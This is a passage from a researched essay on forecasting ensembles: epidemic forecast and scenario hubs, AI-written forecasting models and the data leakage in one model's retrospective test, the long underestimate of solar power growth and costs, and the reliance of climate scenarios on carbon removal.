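Lopez and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found that errors relative to the baseline were largest while cases were rising or falling and smaller at peaks and troughs. However, they sorted forecasts by the week being forecast, while the English evaluation sorted projections by publication date. If a forecast published in a trough misses the coming rise, the English evaluation counts it as a trough error, while Lopez and colleagues count it as a growth error. This probably explains part of the difference.

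### How many models, and which ones

*The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) tested every possible combination of the regularly submitted models at each ensemble size, using European forecasts for five countries. Accuracy usually improved most as ensembles grew from two to four models, then leveled off or improved slowly. As with climate models, correlated errors would help explain why the gains shrank so early.

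Mixing types of models did not clearly improve accuracy. Becker and colleagues found that ensembles of one type of model, such as purely statistical models or models of how a disease spreads, were about as accurate as mixed ensembles. There were few single-type ensembles to compare, but a direct measure of how much the forecasts differed also showed no clear relationship with accuracy. One possible reason is that models of every type use the same reported numbers and miss the same turning points.

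Using only the three to ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks was no better than using every model. An organizer with two teams should therefore look for a few more teams before trying to pick the best.

### Longer projections: the Scenario Modeling Hub

The Scenario Modeling Hub projected up to a year ahead. A large error could mean that the models were wrong or that the scenario did not happen. To tell these apart, Howerton and colleagues looked for *plausible scenario-weeks*, the weeks in which a scenario's assumptions stayed close to reality.

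They first dropped all weeks after an unanticipated variant became dominant. This happened in 7 of the 14 released rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projection began. For the remaining weeks, they compared each scenario's assumptions about vaccination and variants with later data and kept the closest scenario. When they could not tell which of two was closer, they kept both. These steps left 31 percent of all scenario-weeks.

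In these weeks the combined projection, a trimmed linear opinion pool, ranked first for 19 of 42 targets and in the top three for 39. A target is one outcome in one round.

| | Cases | Hospitalizations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Median coverage of single models | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble's error compared with a no-change forecast | 46% lower | 39% lower | 58% lower |
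| Ensemble's error compared with four-week forecasts | 48% higher | 41% higher | 104% higher |

If errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, an interval that contains 40 percent of outcomes would have to be about 3.7 times as wide to contain 95 percent. The ensemble's interval, which contained 79 percent, would have to be about 1.6 times as wide. Combining the models therefore removed much, but not all, of the overconfidence.

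The last row compares the projections with the Forecast Hub's predictions made four weeks before each outcome. Those forecasters usually had much more recent data, so their better results are unsurprising. The no-change forecast is a fairer comparison but easy to beat, because it holds the numbers at their starting level for the whole period.

The projections were less useful for warning of a new wave. When the actual numbers rose, the ensemble's median showed a rise only 24 percent of the time. It showed a decline 23 percent of the time and little change in the rest. Combining the models is part of the cause, because if three models project a wave in three different months, the median of the pool can stay flat throughout. The ensemble's 95 percent quantile showed 46 percent of the increases, but a larger share of its warnings were false than of the median's.

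#### What hindsight adds

Howerton and colleagues chose the plausible scenarios after the fact, which favors the projections. They acknowledge that it may. An official who received four scenarios in 2021 did not know which would turn out closest to reality, and could not ignore the weeks after a new variant arrived. The Forecast Hub's teams had to make one forecast, whatever happened.

The evaluators limited the problem by selecting scenarios for how realistic their assumptions were, not for how accurate their projections were. If the assumptions were the main source of error, the plausible scenario-weeks should have had the best scores. They did for 24 of the 42 targets. For the other 18, projections that rested on less realistic assumptions, or that ran past the arrival of a new variant, scored better, so some projections were accurate even though their assumptions were wrong. Rerunning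 the old models with the vaccination levels and variants that occurred would be a cleaner test.

The projections from Rounds 6 and 7 missed the timing and size of the Delta wave and scored worse than those of any other period, even though their scenarios included a realistic range for how easily Delta spread. Protection from vaccines faded unexpectedly fast, and people changed their behavior after a quiet early summer. The projections for the first Omicron wave were among the best. South Africa had already had its own Omicron wave, so the organizers had early data on the variant.

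Organizers can now follow new variants more closely. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a hub whose teams estimate each variant's current share of infections. The hub included five models between October 2024 and June 2025. Such estimates can show early that a scenario is failing, but they cannot include a variant that has not yet appeared.

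### Forecasting models written by AI

The hubs' public scores also make them a convenient test for AI systems. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a forecasting program. ERA runs and scores each new version, then uses the scores to help choose which version to rewrite next. In a test on the 2024–25 season, its forecasts of COVID-19 admissions had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for CDC's ensemble.

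The researchers ran this test after the season. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, found that it had given ERA an unfair advantage. Hospitals report late or correct their numbers, so the count for the latest week often changes. The teams behind CDC's ensemble had only the preliminary counts, while ERA used the corrected ones. Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest count later changed:

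| Change in the latest count | ERA's WIS divided by the CDC ensemble's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1 to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5 to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10 to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

Where the preliminary counts were right, ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20 percent of ERA's total advantage. The same problem can affect any *hindcast*, a test that runs a model on a past period and should use only what people knew when that period began. Bracher and Funk point out that macroeconomic data have this problem too.

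In the 2025–26 season, Google then submitted forecasts from an ensemble of AI-written models for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV before the outcomes were known. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that this ensemble consistently matched or beat CDC's ensembles. Bracher and Funk note that it led the rankings for all three diseases. This does not contradict their criticism, because Google had revised the method substantially, for example by combining several models instead of selecting one. The result shows that an AI system can, over one season, forecast at least as accurately as dozens of expert teams combined.

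#### Whether AI entries are independent

Accurate AI-written entries are useful even if they resemble existing ones, but their agreement with the human teams is then weak evidence. In the 2024–25 study, Aygün and colleagues gave ERA short public descriptions of eight models from the hub. ERA wrote its own versions, six of which scored better than the originals, and also combined pairs of models into hybrids. Of the 14 AI-written strategies that beat CDC's ensemble in a three-week comparison, ten were hybrids and one was a copy of a hub model. The hybrids most often drew on two hub models, one based on historical averages and the other on recent trends.

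These hybrids probably share errors with the human teams' models. The other three strategies came from ideas that AI research tools proposed, so they may be more independent. But the system selected every program for its score on recent data, and a program that extends the latest trend can score well until the trend changes. Martinson and colleagues describe the models from the real-time test as methodologically diverse, but the European results suggest that different methods can still miss the same turning point.

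A machine-learning model can also inherit other teams' assumptions from its training data. For *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) trained a model partly on epidemics that teams in the influenza Scenario Modeling Hub simulated. If those teams assumed that immunity fades more slowly than it does, the new model may learn the same mistake, even though it has no equation for immunity.

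A hub can measure this directly from every team's past forecasts. It can calculate how strongly an AI entry's errors correlate with the others', separately for weeks when the trend changed, and recompute the ensemble with and without the AI entry. If the entry scores well but hardly improves the ensemble, it is probably a better version of what the hub already had. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) argues for prioritizing independence in disease forecasting. Independence matters more as AI makes new entries easier to produce, because a hub that weights all entries equally could end up mostly averaging variations on one system. In its evaluation of death forecasts, the US Hub scored only one designated model per team, which would limit this problem unless the teams all use the same AI system.

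### What carries over to slower fields

The overconfidence of single models is the result most likely to hold in other fields. It appeared in the American, European and English projects, in both forecasts for the next week and projections for the next year. Epidemic modelers were overconfident even though they could see their errors within weeks and widen their intervals. A team projecting energy use in 2050 can't check its errors that soon, so its intervals deserve at least as much suspicion.

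Combining forecasts should also help in slower fields, but it may help less. The main uncertainty there may be a policy or technology that every team treats the same way, in which case averaging removes only the smaller disagreements.

The hubs' many forecasts provide only limited evidence about turning points. The Scenario Modeling Hub published nearly 1.8 million projections, but only three unexpected variants, Alpha, Delta and Omicron, invalidated its assumptions. Each variant reached all the states at about the same time, so the errors for different states are not independent tests. Still, slower fields have even fewer turning points to learn from, and the hubs' record gives no reason to think that adding more models of the same kind would help predict them.

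As a partial remedy, the Hub's organizers included scenarios with a hypothetical new variant that escapes immunity from Round 13 on. Howerton and colleagues judged that no later variant overturned the assumptions of those rounds. Modelers in other fields could likewise include a scenario for a surprise they cannot yet identify, but such a scenario is harder to prove wrong. After the first Omicron wave, the evaluators had no data on how well new variants escaped immunity, so they could not check whether the hypothetical ones had been realistic.

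## Checking old projections against what happened: solar power

Most energy projections run decades ahead, so nobody can score them week by week as the epidemic hubs score theirs. But modelers have projected the growth of solar power since the 1990s, so many of their projections can now be compared with the capacity actually built, and nearly all of them were too low.

To check an old ensemble, an analyst collects the projections as the teams first published them and picks a quantity whose actual value is now known, such as solar capacity at the end of 2025. The analyst then counts how many projections were too high and how many were too low. If the errors fall on both sides, the teams probably made separate mistakes, while errors on one side suggest a common cause. It is harder to tell whether a projection missed because the model was wrong or because the scenario's conditions never came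 about, a problem the Scenario Modeling Hub also had.

### Projected and actual capacity

The best-known projections come from the *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy. According to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, the IEA projected growth of 16 to 32 percent a year for 1998 to 2010, while actual growth averaged 38 percent. Because growth compounds, capacity grows about 28-fold in 12 years at 32 percent a year and about 48-fold at 38 percent.

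The table compares projections for the end of 2025 by the IEA, the research company BloombergNEF and Finland's LUT University with Jäger-Waldau's (2026) estimate of the actual capacity. A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, though solar panels reach their rated output only in strong sun. The last row adds the 547 GW that the IEA expects for 2026, according to *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026).

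| Published | Projection | Total capacity at the end of 2025 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | LUT, fully renewable electricity | 3,513 |
| 2020 | BloombergNEF, annual outlook | 1,534 |
| 2021 | IEA, net-zero emissions by 2050 | 1,916 |
| 2023 | IEA, stated policies | 1,945 |
| 2023 | IEA, net-zero emissions by 2050 | 2,150 |
| | **Actual** | **2,953** |
| | Expected at the end of 2026 | about 3,500 |

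Two details make the shortfall look larger than it is. The BloombergNEF and IEA projections count the power that reaches the grid, while the actual figure counts the panels' rated output, which is higher. The IEA's 2025 values are also interpolations that assume roughly steady percentage growth up to 2030. If yearly additions in the 2021 net-zero scenario had instead risen in equal steps from about 135 GW in 2020, the total for 2025 would have been about 2,170 GW, still a quarter below the actual figure. The scenario would have come close to the actual figure only if its additions had tripled in 2021 and then stayed constant.

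LUT's projection was too high, so low projections were not inevitable. But LUT was studying how to run the world's power supply entirely on renewable energy. Greenpeace's advanced scenario reached only about 2,000 GW for 2025, even though Greenpeace favors solar power.

The integrated assessment models behind the IPCC's reports also projected a small role for solar. Creutzig, Agoston and colleagues (2017), in *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change*, found that models had consistently underestimated its growth. Earlier projections put solar at 5 to 17 percent of the world's electricity in 2050, according to *Growth of Solar Energy Underestimated*, Fraunhofer ISE's summary of the study. Solar's share was about 2 percent in 2020 (ClimateWorks, *Global Innovation Needs Assessments*, 2021) and already over 8 percent by 2025 (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW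 of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026).

The IEA also repeated the same error from one edition of its outlook to the next. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a well-known graph by Auke Hoekstra that compares successive editions with actual installations. Each edition started from the latest yearly figure, which was higher than the year before, but again assumed that growth would stop and installations would stay at about that level.

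### Learning curves

A model that overestimates the future cost of solar will usually build too little of it. Modelers often project costs with *Wright's law*, under which the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage, the *learning rate*, every time its cumulative production doubles:

cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^*n*

At a learning rate of 20 percent, ten doublings leave 0.8^10, or about 11 percent of the starting cost. Some modelers also set a *floor*, a level below which the cost can never fall. The last column shows the effect of a floor at 40 percent of the starting cost:

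| Doublings | Cumulative production | Cost | Cost with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 33 | 40 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 40 |

The versions of the model with and without a cost floor agree for the first four doublings, so early data cannot show whether the floor is right. After ten doublings, the version with the floor overestimates the cost almost fourfold.

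An error in projected capacity also leads to an error in projected cost. Solar capacity grew from 707 GW in 2020 to 2,953 GW in 2025, or about two doublings. At a 20 percent learning rate, meaning that cost falls 20 percent with each doubling, this growth would lower the cost to 63 percent of its 2020 level. A team that expected only 1,534 GW would have projected a cost of 78 percent of the 2020 level. If its model chose power plants by price, this higher cost would have lowered its projection of solar capacity even further.

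### Costs in a model comparison

The clearest evidence on costs comes from the AMPERE model intercomparison project. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected all 2,905 AMPERE scenarios that included data on how fast the investment cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020, which nine teams had produced with integrated assessment models. The projected decline averaged 2.6 percent a year and was below 6 percent in every scenario, but the actual decline was 15 percent a year.

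| | Decline per year | Cost in 2020 as a share of the cost in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77% |
| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | 54% |
| Long-run trend | about 10% | 35% |
| Actual | 15% | 20% |

Costs fell faster in the 2010s than over the long run, so some of the error was hard to avoid. But extending the long-run trend would have come closer than any of the 2,905 projections. This comparison is slightly unfair to the teams, because Way and colleagues estimated the trend partly from the years the teams were trying to project.

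The nine teams' errors were clearly not independent in the way that matters for averaging. If each team had been equally likely to err too high or too low, regardless of the others, all nine would have erred in the same direction only once in 256 comparisons. A single surprise can also make every team err at once, as the Delta variant did, but it would not explain why the IEA's projections were too low in edition after edition.

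A 2010 forecast of solar costs that used Wright's law was far more accurate for 2020 than any projection by the IEA or the integrated assessment models at the time. Way and colleagues applied a version of Wright's law with error margins, which earlier research had developed and tested on about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies. Because these tests used actual production figures for the forecast period, they show that costs are fairly predictable when future production is known, but they do not predict production itself.

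### Where the scenarios differ

In *Sources of uncertainty in long-term global scenarios of solar photovoltaic technology*, Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2021) examined why solar projections differed across 1,550 scenarios from journals, the IPCC and other influential publications. Projected capacity for 2050 varied by a factor of about 100. They described each scenario by general features and used statistical learning, which finds patterns in data, to test how well those features predicted its solar results.

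Much of the variation among scenarios was associated with the type of organization that produced them, the type of energy model and the policy assumptions. The researchers found this without needing the specific assumptions about technology and costs. IPCC scenarios consistently had less solar capacity and higher investment costs than the others.

These are associations, and unlike the variance calculations for climate models, they do not come from a set in which every model ran every scenario. If universities prefer one type of model and industry groups another, the data cannot fully separate the effect of the organization from that of the model. The result is still useful for building an ensemble, and Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte recommend that the IPCC include more diverse models and methods.

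In pv magazine's *Guessing game with 1550 PV outcome scenarios* (2021), Jaxa-Rozen explains that the IPCC scenarios were also designed to focus mainly on the type and ambition of climate policy and somewhat less on technology. Detailed modeling of solar panels and how they fit into the grid was relatively recent.

### Suspected causes

**Outdated costs.** When costs fall by 15 percent a year, a four-year-old figure is almost twice the current one. Way and colleagues point out that integrated assessment projections reported in 2014 and 2018 still started in 2010. Outdated data could also explain the higher investment costs in IPCC scenarios. But it cannot be the whole cause, because the AMPERE projections also had the wrong rate of decline after 2010.

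Many models included a floor below which the cost of solar power could not fall. Way and colleagues compared floors reported between 1997 and 2020 with actual prices and found that prices had repeatedly fallen below them. They know of no empirical evidence for such floors. Some minimum must exist, since panels need materials and labor, but the modelers set it too high.

**Caps on growth and grid share.** Modelers have a good reason to limit how fast a technology can spread. Many integrated assessment models calculate the cheapest plan as if the future were fully known. If a model assumes that solar gets cheaper as more is built, its plan may include an impossible amount almost at once. But nobody knows the right limit, and any limit that binds reduces the amount of solar in the projection. If nine teams each guess a cautious limit, their errors do not cancel, because they all make the projections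 lower.

Limits on solar's share of the grid can be wrong for twenty years and still reflect a real obstacle, and they are more plausible now than when solar supplied 2 percent of electricity. Øvrebø reports that, according to BloombergNEF, several larger markets are reaching a saturation point, and solar plants there have to switch off for more hours to avoid overloading the grid.

In some models, the cost of solar falls by a fixed percentage a year however much the world builds, so a subsidy that doubles construction has no effect on the cost of panels. This is a serious flaw when testing subsidies, but it probably explains little of the error in past cost projections. Way and colleagues report that Wright's law was already widespread in integrated assessment models. They also found that forecasts based on time alone were about as accurate as those based on production, because solar production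 has grown at a fairly steady rate. A fixed decline of 10 percent a year would have predicted costs reasonably well.

**Shared data.** Carbon Brief calls the IEA "a key reference for all modellers". A team that took its solar costs or growth rates from the IEA would have repeated the IEA's errors, and its agreement with the IEA would have looked like confirmation. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. With each team's list of sources, an auditor could check whether the teams that relied on the IEA made larger errors than the rest.

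**No new policies.** Creutzig and colleagues found that solar-specific policies were crucial to solar power's growth. A scenario that includes only existing policies leaves out every subsidy that governments adopt later, so its projection will be too low if governments keep adding support. Unlike the other causes, this one need not be the modeler's mistake. The modeler may have correctly projected growth under existing policies, and the reader may have taken that projection for a forecast.

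Some of these causes reinforce each other. A high starting cost reduces construction, which slows learning and keeps the cost high. So if an auditor corrects the causes one at a time, the size of each one's contribution will depend on which the auditor corrects first, as it did with the two macroeconomic models.

### The reply that scenarios are not forecasts

The IEA and many modelers reply that their scenarios show what would happen under stated conditions. A critic in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) complains that the agency's answer "boils down to: it's not a forecast". The article also quotes the IEA describing its model as "designed to replicate how energy markets function".

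The reply is sound in principle, as it was for the influenza projections whose assumed vaccination level did not occur. But if missing policies were the main problem, scenarios with ambitious policies should have been about right or too high, and most were too low. Way and colleagues compared electricity costs using only the projections with the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress, and the projected costs were still consistently too high. The IEA's 2021 net-zero scenario assumed a much greater effort than governments have made, yet the world probably built more solar capacity by 2025 than the scenario included.

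Unconditional forecasts from BloombergNEF and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie were also too low, and unmet conditions can't explain the errors. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 BloombergNEF expected the world to install 124 to 157 GW in 2021, and later raised this to 160 to 209 GW. Wood Mackenzie expected installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024, but they soon passed that level.

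pv magazine reports that LUT researchers examined every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 and found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate. Demand also depends on policy, so unmet conditions alone do not explain why the solar projections were so far off.

The reply therefore explains part of the error in the stated-policies scenarios but little of the error in projected costs. Rerunning the old models with the policies that governments later adopted would show how much of the error it explains.

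### Recent editions

The IEA's short-term forecasts have come much closer. In October 2025 it expected nearly 600 GW of new solar capacity that year, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The IEA later counted 605 GW, then raised the figure to 634 GW. This was an easy forecast, though, because three quarters of the year had already passed.

The outlook for 2026 was a better test, because the trend changed. The IEA had predicted a slight slowdown but now expects installations to fall by 14 percent to 547 GW, which would be the first decline in more than a decade. BloombergNEF cut its 2026 forecast from 649 GW in August to 556 GW on November 30. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) attributes most of the cut to China, where developers must now sell their power in competitive auctions instead of receiving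 fixed payments. BloombergNEF expects China to install 243 GW, down from 383 GW in 2025.

Forecasts for later years have also fallen. A year ago, the IEA expected close to 700 GW of new capacity for 2030, and it now expects 632 GW. The trade association SolarPower Europe lowered its forecast of total capacity in 2030 from 7,100 to 6,600 GW, according to its *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026* (2026).

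Anyone who concluded from the record that solar forecasts are always too low, and adjusted them upward, would have done worse than the IEA in 2026. A fixed correction for a past bias works only while the cause of the bias persists, which is a reason to look for that cause. However, one bad year does not show that the old projections were right, since installations of 547 GW would still be about four times the 2020 level.

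It is too early to say whether the long-term projections have improved. The IEA's 2025 outlook includes a scenario, based on existing policies, in which additions average 540 GW a year through 2035, which resembles the flat lines in Hoekstra's graph. Independent methods do not settle the question either. Creutzig and colleagues expected solar to supply 30 to 50 percent of electricity in 2050. A newer model from Sweden's Chalmers University, which learns from the growth of solar and wind power in many countries, puts the share at about 20 percent (Chalmers, *Computational "time machine" shows solar and wind on track for 2°C target*). Both estimates are above the old range of 5 to 17 percent.

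### Why temperature projections did better

Climate models have a much better record on global temperature. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, with the temperatures observed from each projection's publication until 2017 or the end of the projection. Ten were consistent with the observations, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

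The researchers then separated the climate models from their assumptions about emissions. They used the *forcing*, which is how strongly greenhouse gases and other human influences disturb the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square meter. For both the projection and the observations, they calculated:

implied transient climate response = 3.7 × warming / change in forcing

Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a forcing of 1.8 watts per square meter, but the actual forcing was 1.2 and the planet warmed by 0.6°C. The projected warming was 50% too high. But dividing the warming by the forcing and multiplying by 3.7, the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, gives 1.85°C in both cases. The model therefore had the right response to forcing, and its projection was too high because the assumed emissions were wrong.

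By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The standard was fairly lenient, since a projection passed if the 95 percent confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero. Two scenarios that James Hansen's group at NASA published in 1988 had projected too much warming, but passed once the researchers allowed for the scenarios' overly strong forcing. Some early models got the temperature right because their errors canceled. They left out the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them respond too strongly, but they also left out every influence except carbon dioxide.

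The contrast with solar arises partly because the auditors tested climate modelers and energy modelers on different things. Hausfather and colleagues argue that climate modelers cannot be expected to predict emissions, which depend on human behavior, technology and economic growth. Eight of the 17 climate projections had forcing that was significantly too strong or too weak. Energy modelers try to project these human decisions, so auditors cannot treat them as an outside input.

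Errors also affect solar projections differently from climate projections. Over the periods in the audit, warming was roughly proportional to forcing, so a 10 percent error in forcing caused about a 10 percent error in warming. In solar power, lower costs lead to more construction, which lowers costs further, so a small early error can become a large one. Governments also kept changing the rules under which people build solar plants, while the physics of warming stayed the same after 1970.

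Global temperature is also easier to project because it is an average over the whole planet and changes slowly. Its closest counterpart in energy is total demand, which the IEA projected fairly well. Regional rainfall might be a fairer comparison for a small, fast-growing technology like solar power.

An auditor can still apply the idea behind the temperature test to solar power, using the fall in cost per doubling of production in place of warming per unit of forcing. Way and colleagues ran this test on the version of Wright's law they used. They fitted the learning curve to earlier data only, then entered the capacity that the world went on to build. Most of the later solar costs fell within the 95 percent intervals. If an old energy model passes the same test, its error was in the projected amount of solar construction. If it fails, its cost assumptions were wrong regardless of which policies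 governments adopted.

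## Finding what every model assumes: carbon removal in climate scenarios

Analysts could check old solar projections because the years they covered have passed. Nobody can yet do this for assumptions about the second half of this century. Comparing models can't test an assumption either if every team makes it. A variance calculation like Hawkins and Sutton's would attribute none of the variance to that assumption, even if every result depended on it.

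The best-known example is removing carbon dioxide from the air. Most scenarios that keep warming to 2°C or less include huge amounts of removal after 2050. They rely mainly on growing trees or crops, which absorb carbon dioxide, then burning them in power plants, capturing the gas and pumping it underground. Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, counted only one large demonstration plant of this method in the world.

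### How much removal the scenarios contain

*Gross removal* is all the carbon dioxide that people take out of the air. Emissions are *net negative* when gross removal exceeds what people still emit. If the world emits 10 billion tonnes a year and removes 4 billion, net emissions are 6 billion tonnes. If it removes 12 billion, net emissions are minus 2 billion tonnes.

For its Fifth Assessment Report, the IPCC collected 116 scenarios consistent with 2°C of warming. Fuss, Canadell and colleagues (2014), in *Betting on negative emissions*, report that 101 of them had net-negative emissions in the second half of the century. In the 2°C scenarios, bioenergy plants with carbon capture removed 2 to 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050. For comparison, the world's oceans absorb about 9 billion tonnes a year. In some scenarios, removals over the century totalled more than 1,000 billion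 tonnes.

Anderson used a different count in 2015, based on 400 scenarios with at least a 50 percent chance of staying below 2°C. According to Skeptical Science's *The Road to Two Degrees, Part One*, 344 of them assumed large-scale carbon removal. In the other 56, global emissions peaked in 2010, which did not happen. So by 2015, every one of the 400 scenarios that was still possible assumed large-scale removal.

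The 1.5°C pathways relied on removal even more. Of the 90 in the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C, only one avoided net-negative emissions, as Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2020) note in *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets*. The median pathway removed 15.4 billion tonnes a year by 2100.

In the Sixth Assessment Report (2022), biomass plants remove 30 to 780 billion tonnes between 2020 and 2100 in 1.5°C pathways with little or no overshoot, and 170 to 650 billion in 2°C pathways. The teams disagreed widely about the amount, but neither range includes zero.

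### Why separate teams reached the same answer

The teams built their own models but set up the problem in much the same way. Suppose a model includes two ways to deal with one tonne of carbon dioxide. One is to avoid the emission in 2020 for $40, for example by closing a coal plant early. The other is to allow the emission and remove a tonne in 2080 for $200.

Many of these models calculate the cheapest plan for the whole century, with all future conditions specified in advance. The plan must also meet a climate target, which modelers usually applied only in 2100. The planet could get warmer than the target before then, which modelers call *overshoot*, as long as it cooled again by 2100. Both ways of dealing with the tonne therefore meet the target, and the model selects the cheaper one.

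Avoiding the emission looks cheaper, at $40 instead of $200. But the models discount future costs, usually by 5 to 6 percent a year, according to Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*. At 5 percent, the $200 counts as:

200 / 1.05^60 = 200 / 18.7 = about $11

The model therefore postpones the problem. The result depends heavily on the discount rate:

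| Discount rate | What $200 in 2080 counts as in 2020 | Removal cost in 2080 at which a $40 cut in 2020 is equally cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $61 | $131 |
| 3% | $34 | $236 |
| 5% | $11 | $747 |
| 6% | $6 | $1,320 |

The last column helps explain why teams with different cost data could agree. At 5 percent, a team that expects removal to cost $200 gets the same answer as a team that expects $600. Their disagreement about the cost of an untested technology should have been a warning, but it hardly affects the choice.

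Finally, the model can postpone the cut only if its developers have included removal as an option. Biomass was attractive because it also supplies energy, so when carbon has a price, the plants earn money from both the energy and the carbon removal. Most of these models overestimated the cost of solar power, which probably made biomass look better.

Emmerling and colleagues tested the effect of discounting in WITCH, a full-size model. They set a *carbon budget*, a limit on total emissions over the century, of 1,000 billion tonnes. When they lowered the discount rate from 5 to 2 percent, net-negative emissions fell from 46 to 16 percent of the budget, or by about 300 billion tonnes. The carbon price needed in 2020 rose from $21 to $55 a tonne, because more of the emissions cuts had to start at once.

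They repeated the runs with different removal options. Each additional percentage point in the discount rate raised net-negative emissions by 11.7 percent of the budget when the model could use both biomass and machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air. With biomass alone the increase was 5.7 percent, and without either it was 1.6 percent. The discount rate and the removal options interact, as climate models and scenarios do. A comparison that varied only the discount rate, in models without removal, would have suggested that discounting has little effect on net-negative emissions.

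A discount rate of 5 percent is close to market interest rates, and a model of how investors behave may need such a rate. But economists surveyed about long-term problems recommend around 2 to 3 percent, and a high rate shifts the work to later generations, who will also suffer most of the damage. Emmerling and colleagues therefore recommend lower rates. Whichever rate is right, all nine models use 5 percent, so readers can't tell from a table of their results that the rate was a choice.

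### The criticism and the modelers' replies

Fuss and colleagues warned that removal could become a "dangerous distraction". They listed four things nobody knew well enough:

- whether there is enough land, biomass and safe storage
- how forests and oceans, which now absorb much of the carbon dioxide people emit, would respond to removal
- what an untested technology would cost and who would pay
- whether the public and governments would accept it

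Some of them were modelers themselves, and they thought the 2°C limit would probably require carbon removal. They wanted research to establish how much removal the world could count on.

Anderson and Peters went further and called reliance on removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". The scenarios typically needed one to two times the area of India to grow biomass. If governments cut emissions slowly because they expect removal, and it then fails, high warming becomes unavoidable and poor communities with low emissions suffer most. The world ends up cooler than planned if governments plan without removal and it turns out to work. They concluded that governments should support research on removal but plan as if it will not work at scale.

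Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016) reprints a letter in which the physicist Klaus Lackner and colleagues defended carbon removal. They argued that nobody had shown that faith in removal delays other action. In their view, countries fail to cut emissions because each hopes others will do the work, and giving up on removal would not change that. Anderson and Peters answered that scenarios without removal include far less fossil fuel use. This is good evidence that removal delays emissions cuts in the models, but it does not show that removal has delayed cuts by any government.

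One reply from modelers is that their models are "neither predictive nor directive", as Wilson, Kriegler and colleagues (2017) put it in *Evaluating Process-Based Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change Mitigation*. A scenario with removal shows one way to meet a target without recommending it. This is a fair reply, but it is little help to an official who sees removal in nearly every scenario and cannot tell that the setup favored it.

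Much of the scenarios' reliance on carbon removal follows from arithmetic. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the budget for 1.5°C is so small that any realistic plan exceeds it. Hilaire, Minx and colleagues (2019), in *Negative emissions and international climate goals*, reviewed 138 studies, many of them by modelers, and found no way to reach 1.5°C without removal. For 2°C they found scenarios with none, though these required much steeper cuts in the near term. The arithmetic therefore explains the reliance on removal well for 1.5°C but poorly for 2°C. Of the 2°C scenarios without special limits on technology, lifestyles or the timing of policy, 85 percent removed more than 300 billion tonnes, but much of that removal was the cheapest option under the usual settings rather than a necessity.

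van Vuuren, Hof and colleagues (2017), in *Open discussion of negative emissions is urgently needed*, turned the criticism around. They agreed that nearly all 2°C scenarios used removal while investment in it remained small. But they warned that if governments made no explicit decision soon, removal would be "forced on us", because too little of the budget would be left to meet the targets any other way.

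### What happened when modelers changed the setup

#### A limit on peak warming

Johansson and colleagues tested what the target itself contributes. Peters, one of the critics, worked with the modelers on this study. They first ran a detailed energy model called GET-Climate with a target for 2100 and noted the warming it reached in that year. Then they ran it again with the rule that temperature must never exceed that level. The results are totals for 2020 to 2100, in billions of tonnes:

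| Target | Net-negative emissions | Gross removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6°C in 2100, overshoot allowed | 400 | 1,010 |
| Never above 1.6°C | 170 | 980 |
| 1.8°C in 2100, overshoot allowed | 240 | 810 |
| Never above 1.8°C | 80 | 800 |

The ceiling cut net-negative emissions by more than half but hardly changed gross removal. Emissions fell faster in the first decades, but the world could emit more later in the century because removal offset the extra emissions. So the date of the target explains why the scenarios overshoot, but not why they contain so much removal in total.

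The remaining net-negative emissions in GET-Climate compensated for methane and nitrous oxide, which come largely from farming and are expensive to avoid. A second, much simpler model, in which emissions of these gases were set in advance, had almost no net-negative emissions under a ceiling. The ceiling raised the cost of cutting emissions in both models. At 1.6°C, the cost in GET-Climate rose from 1.54 to 1.64 percent of the discounted value of future economic output. These figures leave out the climate damage that a lower peak would avoid.

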